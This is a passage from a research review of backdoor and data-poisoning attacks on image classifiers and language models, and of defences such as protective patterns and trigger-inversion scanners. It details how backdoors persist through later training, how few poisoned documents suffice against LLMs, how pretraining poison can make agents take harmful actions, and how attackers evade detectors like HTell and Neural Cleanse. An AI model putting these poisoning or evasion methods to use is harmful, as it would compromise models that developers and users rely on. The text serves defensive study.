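Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* that ordinary backdoors wear off as a model learns later tasks. They planted three existing types in the first task of Split CIFAR-10, one of them a fixed patch much like the white square, and tracked them through the other four tasks. With LwF, the average success rates over the five tasks were between 73% and 75%, and they fell as training went on. In a run with generative replay, they tracked a picture of a dog that each backdoor initially caused the model to classify as a cat. One attack stopped working on the picture at the second task, another at the third and the last at the fourth.

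This seems to contradict Umer and Polikar, whose success rates on the same dataset were 99% and 100%. The main difference is that they poisoned the last task and tested the model straight afterwards, so no later training could weaken the backdoor, whereas the backdoors in Guo and colleagues had to survive up to four clean tasks. Both results can be true, since an attacker may be able to use poison in a later task to attack an earlier one without the effect lasting once the model learns something new.

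It is harder to explain why the backdoors of Zhong and colleagues survived nine further tasks on shuffled digits. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ordinary backdoors faded from models trained with LwF even though those models stayed more than 80% accurate on clean images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that backdoors fade because the model forgets everything, since they should then last longest in models that forget least. LwF may preserve only the behavior that later training exercises. It keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's on each new task's images, and none of those images has the trigger. A generative model that copies the trigger into its replayed images would instead help preserve the backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

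Guo and colleagues then built backdoors that last. In one version, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss for every task. In the other, the attacker controls the training of a single task and places the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for it, which tend to change little afterwards. With LwF, the two versions succeeded 92% and 90% of the time on average, with no marked decline. The single-task version succeeded at least 82% of the time in all 36 combinations of six learners, two networks and three datasets. It also worked on text, in a sequence of ten tasks made from newsgroup posts. Adding a baseball player's name to posts about hockey made the model classify them as baseball, and this still worked 85% of the time at the end of the sequence.

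The choice of neurons was essential, because a backdoor placed in randomly chosen neurons began to fail as soon as the model learned a second task. Someone who only supplies training images can't choose where in the network the backdoor goes, so these experiments do not show that poisoned data alone can produce a lasting one. They are more relevant to a defender who downloads training code or a partly trained model from strangers. An attacker with access only to the data could instead poison a late task, shortly before using the backdoor, or renew the poison in several tasks.

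### Poison under one label helps an attack with another

Poison in one class can also harm another. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes an attack designed to make a model give any image any label the attacker chooses. Each class in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet had its own trigger. The trigger for "frog", for example, makes the model call any image a frog. Triggers for similar classes shared parts.

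One experiment tested whether poison under one label helps an attack with another. The researchers planted a single poisoned image under each of 100 labels, then added more and more poisoned images under the other 900. The attack's success rate for the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%, although each still had only one poisoned image.

The additional poison was almost as effective when it was concentrated in fewer labels. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the success rate for the 100 classes was 73% when the other 4,500 images were spread over 900 labels, and 68% when they were spread over only 100 other labels.

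Suppose an attacker wants airplanes to be classified as frogs. A defender who checked every image labelled "frog" would find one bad image among roughly 1,300, but would miss thousands of others that strengthen the attack and have labels such as "lizard" or "teapot". A defender who matched the attacker class by class, as in the earlier budget calculations, would have only one protective image to counter all of these. The experiment always left the one bad "frog" image in place, so it does not show whether deleting that image would have stopped the attack.

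The effect depends on how the attacker designs the triggers. When Schneider and colleagues gave each class an unrelated random pattern, poison under other labels did not help at all. To choose patterns that shared the right parts, the attacker needed a public image classifier that organises the classes much as the victim's does. The triggers that worked best were also easy to see.

The attack's success also varies by class. With two poisoned images under each of the 1,000 labels, the average success rate was about 80%. The rate was at least 98% for half the classes, but zero for at least one. With two poisoned images per class in a dataset of 6,000 classes, the average fell to 47%.

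Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, reached a 72% success rate on the 1,000 classes with two poisoned images per class and triggers that people can barely see. With the same number of poisoned images, the earlier method reached only 0.4% when it blended its pattern into the whole image. Lin and colleagues designed their triggers using a convolutional network. Against a vision transformer, a different type of network, the success rate was only 5%, but it rose to 75% with eight poisoned images per class. Attackers who don't know what type of model the victim will train may therefore need several times as much poison.

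### Clean text does not dilute the poison

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough training set would make a few poisoned examples harmless. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and trained the larger models on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words and word fragments. This was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

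The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard amount of training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller, but the attack worked equally well on both. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered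 much more than the amount of clean data.

Most of the theorems treat the poisoning budget as a share of the data, which fits this result poorly. If the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays at 250, the share they need shrinks as the training set grows. The number might stay constant because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the number might change for bigger ones. The gibberish experiments stopped at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, and that stage resembles the later tasks in continual learning. In the language-switching experiment, further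 training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed poison through these later stages. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor survived and could make an agent take a harmful action chosen by the attacker. They trained all three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. The attack worked better on the larger models, which fits the idea that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. Because the amount of text was fixed, the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents needed for such an attack stays constant as training sets grow.

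Larger models do not always retain more of a poison's effect than smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that had no trigger and made models favour one of two named things over the other. After instruction fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The effect of size may therefore depend on the type of poison.

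The harm from poison may also depend on when during training it is measured. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during pretraining and with model size. Those experiments used gibberish or text in another language as poison and measured general damage to the model rather than a backdoor.

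## Experiments with a protective pattern added to every class

A defender who can't find the poison may still be able to weaken its effect. Muhammad Umer described one way to do this in the 2023 dissertation *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, and a journal article of the same name followed in 2024. The defence counters the attack by Umer and Polikar, in which a pattern too faint for people to see makes a model fail on a task it learned earlier. During training, the defender also teaches the model a random pattern that people can see, which should outweigh the attacker's hidden one.

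The defender doesn't need to know the attacked task, the attacked class, or the shape, size and position of the attacker's pattern. The method aims to classify poisoned images correctly rather than find and remove them, and it does not depend on a particular continual-learning algorithm. The experiments used versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and several replay learners, some replaying stored images and others generated ones. *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* reports that the protective pattern made these learners considerably more robust.

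The protective pattern can override the attacker's pattern only in an image that contains both. An attacker has no reason to add the protective pattern to a test image, so the defender would have to add it to every input, since any of them might contain the attacker's pattern. Several defences for models that are trained only once do this.

### A backdoor that belongs to the defender

*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) introduces PDB, a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor in the model, and applies it to CIFAR-10.

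1. The defender obtains clean images equal to 10% of the training set. That is 5,000 images, or about 500 per class. The defender might buy them, collect them or generate them.
2. The defender adds a patch to each one and moves its label one place along the list of classes. Patched airplanes become "car", patched cars become "bird", and patched trucks, at the end of the list, become "airplane".
3. The model trains on these images together with the received data, including any poison. Each patched image appears five times in every pass through the data, and the training also uses noisy copies.
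4. After training, the defender adds the patch to every input and moves the model's answer one place back.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned the model so that a white square triggers the label "frog". The defender adds the protective patch to an image of an airplane that contains the white square. The square pushes the prediction toward "frog", and the patch pushes it toward "car". If the patch has the stronger effect, the model outputs "car", which the defender maps back to "airplane". An ordinary backdoor would not work as the defence because it gives every image the same label, so the defender could not recover the true class.

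The training data contain no images with both patterns, so the model does not directly learn which one to follow. The defender therefore has to make the patch as strong as possible, which is why the third step uses repetition and noise.

Poison-to-Poison (*P2P*; Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models fine-tuned on untrusted text. The defender copies some training examples, adds a harmless trigger to the copies and gives them new labels. In a task with the labels 0 and 1, the copies get 2 and 3. For tasks with longer answers, such as summaries, the defender instead puts a fixed prefix before the correct answer. The copies make up 20% to 30% of the data. At test time, the defender adds the harmless trigger to every input.

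Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, had earlier proposed NAB, which puts the defender's pattern only on training images that look poisoned. A detector flags 5% of the training set, and a second program guesses each flagged image's true label. If the guess differs from the given label, the defender relabels the image and stamps a tiny black patch in its corner. The model learns to ignore the trigger when the stamp is also present, so the defender stamps every test input. NAB doesn't need protective samples in every class, but it depends on the detector finding enough of the poisoned images.

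*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents MB-Defense, a method for language models that learn to follow instructions. The defender inserts four meaningless triggers, such as "mn", into the training data, each in 1% of the examples, and pairs each trigger with its own string of random words. After training the model on this data, the defender adds the same triggers to 128 clean examples and trains the model to give the normal answer instead of the random words. The method adds nothing at test time. Kim and Lee reason that the model handles different triggers partly through a shared mechanism, so training away the defender's backdoors should also remove the attacker's.

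The table shows averages over the attacks in each experiment. For MB-Defense, accuracy is the share of 218 test instructions that the model followed, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Test | Attacks | Accuracy on clean inputs, without and with defence | Attack success, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAB | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.0%, 92.4% | 99.5%, 0.5% |
| NAB | Tiny-ImageNet | 3 | 64.4%, 62.8% | 99.6%, 0.9% |
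| PDB | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 92.9%, 91.4% | 95.0%, 0.7% |
| PDB | Tiny-ImageNet | 6 | 71.1%, 73.0% | 99.6%, 0.0% |
| P2P | Film reviews, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6 | 95.8%, 96.4% | 99.9%, 7.8% |
| MB-Defense | Instructions, Llama2-7B | 8 | 45.4%, 52.8% | 88.5%, 1.4% |

The gains in accuracy arise partly because the defended models are compared with models that the attacks had damaged. On Tiny-ImageNet, two of the six attacks had cut the undefended model's accuracy to just over 60%. Against the other four, PDB lowered accuracy by between two and three and a half percentage points. MB-Defense was also compared with a damaged model. Another model, Qwen3-8B, followed 90% of the instructions after training on clean data, 78% on average with an attack, and 80% with both the attack and the defence.

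NAB did much worse when Wei and colleagues tested it. One attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 77% of the time, and the average attack success rate on Tiny-ImageNet was 99%. They were comparing NAB with their own method and used a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, whereas Liu and colleagues used convolutional networks. Still, a success rate of 99% instead of 1% suggests that NAB is sensitive to its detector and settings.

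### An attack can fail and still cause an error

An attack counts as successful only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. If the attacker wants an airplane with a white square to be classified as "frog" and the model classifies it as "horse", the attack has failed, but the model is still wrong. With NAB, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.5%, but only 73% of the images with a trigger got the correct label, compared with 87% for a competing defence. NAB's figure is lower because it trains on guessed labels, which are often wrong.

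Liu and colleagues therefore added a check that compares the model's answers with and without the stamp and rejects the input if they differ. With this check, the system either rejected or correctly classified 99.4% of the images with a trigger, but it also rejected 3.4% of clean ones. This is worthwhile where a person can handle the rejected inputs, but it would be less useful in a car that has to read a road sign immediately.

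PDB's shifted labels can hide errors that the attack still causes. Suppose the white square overrides the patch and the model answers "frog". The defender shifts this label back one place, to "dog". The attack then counts as a failure because the final label is not the attacker's target, even though the patch didn't prevent the error. An attack success rate near zero is therefore weaker evidence for PDB than for a defence that leaves the labels alone. The share of triggered images given the correct label would show whether such errors remain, but the main comparisons report only attack success and accuracy on clean images.

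Wei and colleagues have other evidence that the defender's patch suppresses the trigger. In an attack that used a fixed patch much like the white square, they measured how much the trigger changed the activity of the network's neurons. Adding the defender's patch greatly reduced this change in both the first and the last part of the network, so the translated labels probably don't explain the whole result, at least for that attack.

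Kim and Lee measured correct behaviour directly for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. After the defence, the model followed between 69% and 79% of instructions that contained the attacker's trigger, compared with 76% to 79% of ordinary ones. In this model, the defence blocked the attacker's chosen behaviour and mostly restored normal behaviour.

### How many protective samples are enough

The earlier budget calculations did not settle whether adding protective samples brings diminishing returns or whether their number has to pass a threshold before they work. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and the number of images the detector flagged. The table shows the success rate of an attack whose trigger differs from image to image.

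| Images flagged | 500 poisoned | 2,500 poisoned | 5,000 poisoned | 10,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 1.1% | 29.0% | 53.7% | 82.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Against 5,000 poisoned images, flagging 500 cut the attack's success rate roughly in half. If every further 500 had reduced it by the same proportion, flagging 2,500 would have left a success rate of 4.5%, but the actual rate was 0.5%. Protection therefore rose faster than the exponential formula predicts, which suggests a threshold between 500 and 2,500 flagged images. If protective samples generally behave this way, spreading a small number of them over many classes could waste most of them.

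The ratio of poisoned to flagged images does not explain the results by itself. The attack succeeded 29% of the time at a ratio of five to one with 500 flagged images, but only 0.6% of the time at four to one with 2,500 flagged images. The absolute number of stamped images seems to matter too, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of examples to learn what the stamp means.

Unlike the protective samples in the budget calculations, these stamped images contain the attacker's own trigger and replace poisoned images instead of being added alongside them. With 500 poisoned images and 500 flagged, a good detector may have left hardly any poison for the stamp to counteract. Flagging too many images also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 94.7% to 90.7% when the detector flagged 5,000 but only 500 contained poison.

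Liu and colleagues briefly tried something closer to a blanket defence, which they call backdoor vaccination. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and defends against it, hoping the protection carries over to other triggers. A defence trained against a simple patch somewhat weakened two other attacks. But the defender in this test already knew the false label, so the result does not show that vaccination works when the defender has to guard against every possible label.

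PDB doesn't require any examples of the poison. Wei and colleagues gave the defender its usual 10% of clean images and varied the attacker's share of CIFAR-10 from 1% to 40%. None of the three attacks succeeded more than 2% of the time at any level. At 40%, the attacker had 20,000 images, or about 2,000 from each true class, against roughly 500 protective images per class. A strong protective pattern may therefore need far fewer than one sample per poisoned image. However, the imbalance is smaller than it looks, because each of the 5,000 protective images is shown five times per pass, giving 25,000 viewings before counting the noisy copies.

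Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training images are spread over 200 classes, so a 10% reserve contains about 50 protective images per class instead of 500. The attacks still failed completely. This fits the idea that a model that learns to follow the patch on some classes will also follow it on others, as in the earlier calculation with carry-over. But the dataset, the network and the number of poisoned images per true class also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having fewer protective images per class.

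Adding more defensive triggers can also make things worse. Kim and Lee tried different numbers of triggers on Qwen3-1.7B, again putting each one in 1% of the training examples.

| Defensive triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

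The columns show how often four kinds of attack trigger still made the model abusive. With six defensive triggers, the protection failed. Kim and Lee suggest that the model saw so many odd patterns paired with odd answers that it learned to give a special response to anything unusual, including the attacker's trigger. The total share of protective examples also rose from 1% to 6%, so the number of triggers may not be the only cause.

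An experiment on Llama2-7B kept the number of triggers at four and compared shares of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% for each. Only 1%, or about 520 examples per trigger, reliably stopped all the attacks. The smaller shares failed against the inserted sentence and the unusual sentence structure. A defender can therefore use too little or too much, and has no obvious way to tell how much is enough without knowing the attacker's trigger.

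Nearly all of these tests use class-agnostic attacks, in which the attacker spreads the poison over many true classes, much as the defender spreads the protection. Liu and colleagues also tried giving each true class its own false label, with the poison still spread over all ten classes. NAB reduced the success rate of two such attacks from over 90% to below 3%.

The most important case for a defender who doesn't know the target is an attacker who poisons only one class. With 2,500 images, the attacker could put five poisoned airplanes in the training set for every protective airplane in PDB. None of the experiments above measures how much protection a defender loses by not knowing the target. To measure this, an experiment would have to give two defenders the same number of protective samples. One would put them all in the attacked class, and the other would divide them among all classes.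 Repeating this with 10, 100 and 200 classes would show whether protection weakens as the calculations predict or carries over from one class to another.

### Is the defender's pattern the stronger one?

Umer's dissertation calls the visible decoy the "stronger" pattern and the faint one the "weaker". The visible one is stronger to human eyes, but a neural network may respond differently. Umer and Polikar used a faint pattern that worked almost every time on Split CIFAR-10.

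In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that invisible triggers sometimes stand out more inside a network than visible ones. They suspect that because invisible triggers change the pixels so little, the network has to react more strongly to them for the attack to work. If so, a decoy needs enough training to produce a stronger response in the network than the attacker's trigger does, and being easier to see is not enough.

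An attacker could also use a visible trigger. Umer and Polikar chose a faint pattern because anyone who audited the data could easily spot a visible one. The attacker must then choose between a trigger that an inspector might notice and one that a decoy might overpower. But the attacker faces this choice only if somebody looks at the images, and most training sets are too large for that.

PDB's results show that a defensive pattern can beat some visible triggers. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell to 0.4% against a fixed patch and 0.7% against a second picture blended into the image. PDB relies on the defender's control over training, which Wei and colleagues call the "home field" advantage, rather than on the attacker being cautious. The defender can use a large patch, repeat it often and give it extra weight, while an attacker who only supplies data can't do any of this.

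The defender can use a pattern that no ordinary image can contain. Image software usually represents brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but PDB's patch has the value 2. An attacker who submits image files cannot copy the patch, and a search through possible ordinary images will not find it.

Secrecy matters because an attacker who could copy the protective pattern could use it to undermine the defense. If the defender always stamps a black patch in the top left corner, as in NAB, the attacker could add both the white square and the black patch to images of airplanes and label them "frog". The model would then learn to predict "frog" when it sees the square, even if the patch is present. Choosing the pattern at random after the data arrive would make this attack much harder. In continual learning, the defender may have to change the pattern between tasks if the attacker has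 had a chance to discover it.

Attackers can also use a weak trigger in the training data to avoid detection and a stronger version on test inputs, as Xu and colleagues describe. A protective pattern that overrides the weak trigger might not override the stronger one. None of the seven attacks in the main tests of PDB does this. All seven change pixels artificially, so the tests also provide little evidence about semantic triggers, such as an ordinary object in the photographed scene.

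There is slightly more evidence for text. Kim and Lee tested a natural-sounding phrase at the start of a prompt and found the same general pattern as with their artificial triggers. They also checked whether the model responds similarly to the attacker's and the defender's triggers. Before the second stage of training, the two caused changes inside the model that overlapped far more than chance would predict. But for a rare-word trigger, a harmless invented word produced about as much overlap as the defender's triggers, so the model may partly have been reacting to any strange word. For triggers based on sentence structure, the defender's triggers overlapped with the attacker's about two to three times as much as a harmless paraphrase did, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism.

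*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a related defence that uses an extra branch of the network, rather than a pattern, as the decoy. Poisoned examples are often easy to learn, so the branch should absorb them early in training. In one comparison, this reduced the success rate of three standard attacks to 0%. The researchers then designed poison to avoid the branch. This attack succeeded 99.8% of the time in the main part of the network and only 56% of the time in the branch. These figures are for the two parts separately, not the finished model, but they show that an attacker who knows the method can undermine its assumption that the branch will absorb the poison.

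All of these methods also assume that the defender trains the model. Someone who downloads a finished model does not, and the attack that Xu and colleagues propose tampers with training itself. The methods do not address attacks without a trigger, such as the one by Shafahi and colleagues, because the test image contains no pattern for the decoy to override.

### Protection that has to last through later tasks

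PDB, NAB, P2P and MB-Defense all prepare a model from one fixed body of data, but in continual learning the protection has to survive further training. A decoy is a learned response to a pattern, so it may fade as ordinary backdoors did in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. The defender could teach it again with every task, which would take the extra work calculated earlier for renewing protection in all the old classes. Replay might do some of this reteaching automatically. Zhong and colleagues observed that a generative model can copy an attacker's trigger into its imitation images, so it could presumably copy a decoy as well.

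Shifted labels would also need adjustment. A model that has learned only airplanes and cars has no "bird" label to assign to a patched car. The defender could shift labels within each task, or create a second label for every class, as P2P does. The second option would let old classes keep their labels when new ones arrive.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks via Purification* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks every class in each new task as it arrives, without adding a protective pattern. The method first sets aside any image whose label does not belong to the task. In Split CIFAR-10, this would catch an airplane labelled "frog" among the ships and trucks. It then uses a pretrained network to turn the remaining images into lists of numbers and divides each class into two groups. Images that share a trigger tend to lie close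 together, so the method treats the more compact group as suspicious.

The model first trains on the images that passed. It then adds back some of the suspicious images, with corrected labels, if they would push the model in a similar direction to clean data. Each task gets its own small network, called an expert, which stays fixed afterwards. Lin and colleagues report better results than strong continual-learning methods on several benchmarks.

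This defence treats every class the same way, so it does not have to divide a stock of protective samples among them. It can miss poisoned images, though, because it skips classes with fewer than ten images. It also keeps a whole class if the smaller group makes up more than 35% of it and the class is not unusually large, since such a split may just reflect natural variety. This rule protects clean data, but it would also let through an attacker who controlled, say, 40% of the images with one label.

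The timing of the check matters because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a fixed expert keeps any backdoor it has learned. A decoy would have to overpower that backdoor for as long as the model was in use, but if the defender removes the poison before training, the model never learns from it.

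## Experiments that search every class or every training example

A defender can search everywhere an attack might be instead of preparing every class for one. Someone who downloads a finished model can check each label for a backdoor, and a defender who still has the training data can search it for poison before training the final model.

### The smallest change that produces each label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced a search that treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean model classify every picture as a frog requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small white square is enough if the model has a backdoor for "frog".

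The defender takes each label t in turn and looks for the smallest trigger that turns clean images from all the other classes into t. A trigger consists of a pattern P and a mask M, whose values between 0 and 1 set how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It changes an image x into

(1 − M) · x + M · P.

A computer adjusts P and M to minimise

L(t) + α‖M‖₁,

where L(t) is low when the model gives the changed images the label t, ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and so measures the trigger's size, and α sets the balance between the two. Researchers call this trigger inversion.

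The defender then checks whether one label's trigger is much smaller than the rest. In one infected model that recognises 43 German traffic signs, the median trigger size was 64, but one label's trigger was only 16, a gap of 3.65 times the typical spread. If trigger sizes in a clean model follow a normal distribution, a given label's trigger would be that far below the median about once in 7,600 times.

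The method needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but no poisoned ones. It also produces a rough copy of the trigger, which the defender can use to filter inputs or retrain the model.

A model with K labels requires K searches if the trigger works on inputs of every class. If the trigger works only on airplanes, the smallest change that makes the model label every picture a frog may be large, so the frog label no longer stands out as an outlier. The defender then has to search each pair of a true class and a false label separately, which takes K(K − 1) searches, or 9,900 for 100 classes.

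*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse took more than 55 hours to scan a model with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even though it searched only for triggers that work on every class. Searching all 999,000 pairs of source and target class at the same speed per search would take more than six years.

### What many searches do to false alarms

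Every search is also an opportunity for a false alarm. If a test wrongly flags 1% of clean labels, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent tests is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 9,900 pairs, the defender should expect about 99 false alarms.

The defender can fix this by requiring moderately stronger evidence. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 9,900 tests near 1%, each test can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 2.3 standard deviations to 4.8, so a backdoor's signal must be about twice as strong as if the defender knew which pair to test. Protective samples can scale much worse, as the budget calculations showed. For a defender who searches, not knowing the target mainly adds computing time.

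Some false alarms, however, come from natural features of the classes, and a stricter threshold does not remove them. For example, pasting a dog's nose onto pictures of cats may make a clean model classify them as dogs. Shen and colleagues found many clean models with such features, which Neural Cleanse mistakes for triggers. To tell the two apart, they search in both directions between a pair of classes. When the classes resemble each other, a small change makes the model mistake either one for the other, whereas a backdoor usually works in only one direction. In one infected model, a small pattern made the model classify every image of class 13 as class 1, but the reverse was much harder.

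### Shortcuts through the search

Shen and colleagues also reduced the number of searches that have to run to the end. Their method, K-Arm, chooses which label or pair to work on next, based on the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines. It runs each search briefly, then repeatedly picks one whose trigger has been shrinking fast and continues it. The choice is partly random, so a search that progressed slowly at first can still be continued.

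A simpler shortcut that keeps only the most promising labels after ten steps classified just 58% of models correctly on average, because the attacker's label may look unpromising at first. Shen and colleagues report that K-Arm had 31% better accuracy than Neural Cleanse and took first place in a series of blind contests. K-Arm needs fewer than 20 clean images per class but does not cover large triggers such as colour filters.

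*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that needs no search. It uses only the network's head, the final part that turns the internal description of an image into a score for each class. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of descriptions that the head assigns to the false label. HTell therefore feeds random numbers into the head and checks whether it assigns too many of these inputs to one class. HTell identified 99.0% of 4,850 infected models, wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones and took 13 milliseconds per model. Neural Cleanse took more than a day for a vision transformer with 200 classes.

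Even a false-alarm rate of 2.1% matters when most models are clean. If ten of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, HTell would flag about ten infected models and 21 clean ones.

HTell also needs thresholds that separate clean models from infected ones, which Yu and colleagues set using 85 clean and 485 infected models. The signal is also weaker when the attacker poisons less of the data. In a test on three sizes of network, HTell found all 48 infected models when 10% of the data was poisoned, but 43 of 48 when 1% was.

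An attacker who trains the model can evade HTell by training a clean model first, freezing its head and then planting the backdoor in the earlier layers. This requires control over training, which an attacker who only supplies data doesn't have. Against this attack, HTell detected only 11% of the infected models on CIFAR-10 and 5% on the traffic signs. Probing one block earlier raised detection to about 90%, though an attacker could presumably freeze that block too.

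### Attacks with many false labels

An outlier test assumes that most labels are normal. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will not infect many labels. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) shows that infecting more labels can hide the attack better. Its attack uses one trigger whose effect depends on the true class. For example, the white square could shift every label to the next one in the list, as the defender's patch does in PDB.

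When the square led to a single false label on CIFAR-10, that label's trigger was clearly the smallest, and Neural Cleanse found it. In the tests with two or more false labels, the triggers were all similar in size, and Neural Cleanse classified the model as clean. No small pattern makes the model label every image a frog, because the square has that effect only on images from certain classes. A search over pairs of a true class and a false label might still succeed, since an attack with ten false labels puts a backdoor in only ten of CIFAR-10's 90 pairs. That would take nine times as many searches, and Wang, Tian and colleagues did not try it.

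Five other defences had similar trouble. All six cut the attack's success rate from 97.4% to about 12% or less when it used one false label, but the rate stayed above 70% in half of the tests with several false labels.

This cover weakens the attack, because several false labels are harder for a model to learn than one. With 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 88% with one false label and 44% with ten. Wang, Tian and colleagues recovered part of the loss by giving similar classes the same false label where possible, and by choosing false classes that look very different from the true one. With ten labels, their procedure assigns airplanes the label "dog". An attacker who only cares about getting airplanes classified as frogs can fix that pair and let the procedure choose the others, so the other nine classes could serve as camouflage.

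A small poisoning budget still limits such an attacker. Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the six defences, picks out the examples that a model learns fastest. It kept the improved ten-label attack's success rate under 1% with 100 poisoned images, but the attack succeeded 62% of the time with 300.

Yu and colleagues adapted HTell to models in which every class has its own false label. They compared the combined responses of all classes with the average for clean models. This version detected the backdoor in 693 of 700 such models, but it cannot identify the labels involved.

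### A class that is not on the list

Searching every label still assumes that the attacked inputs belong to classes the defender knows about. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack that breaks this assumption. The attacker adds training images of something outside the model's task and labels them all as one known class. For instance, a face-recognition lock could learn to accept a stranger as an employee, with no trigger needed.

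They tested this by removing one CIFAR-10 class from the list of labels and giving all its training images another class's label. The resulting models gave the false label to 93% of new images from the removed class. Their accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models.

Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.60 on these models and 0.36 on a ten-class subset of Tiny-ImageNet. An AUC of 1 is perfect and guessing normally gives 0.5, but lower scores were possible here because a detector also had to identify the right label.

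The new detector searches for an input that the model classifies confidently even though its internal representation resembles none of the known classes. It scored 0.89 and 0.77 with 30 clean images per known class. For some hidden classes, the inputs it found had recognisable features, such as the crossed shape of an airplane's body and wings. The attacker in these tests mislabelled every available image of the hidden class (5,000 on CIFAR-10), so the results provide little evidence about smaller amounts of poison.

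### Searching for what a language model would say

A language model has no short list of labels to search, because an attacker can choose any text as the output. Trigger inversion also works poorly on text, because words cannot be adjusted in small steps as pixels can. Some words also make an output more likely without any backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a review positive. The paper therefore excludes such words from its search, but its method needs clean prompts for every response that the attacker might have chosen.

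BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains the idea. Suppose a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed piece of propaganda. Given an ordinary prompt followed by the first word of the propaganda, the model tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. After any other first word, the continuation depends on the prompt. BAIT tries every token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary as the first one and looks for a continuation that stays the same across prompts. It therefore runs one search per token instead of going through an endless list of possible outputs.

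*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT does not need the model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes another test of BAIT, on three OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's public interface.

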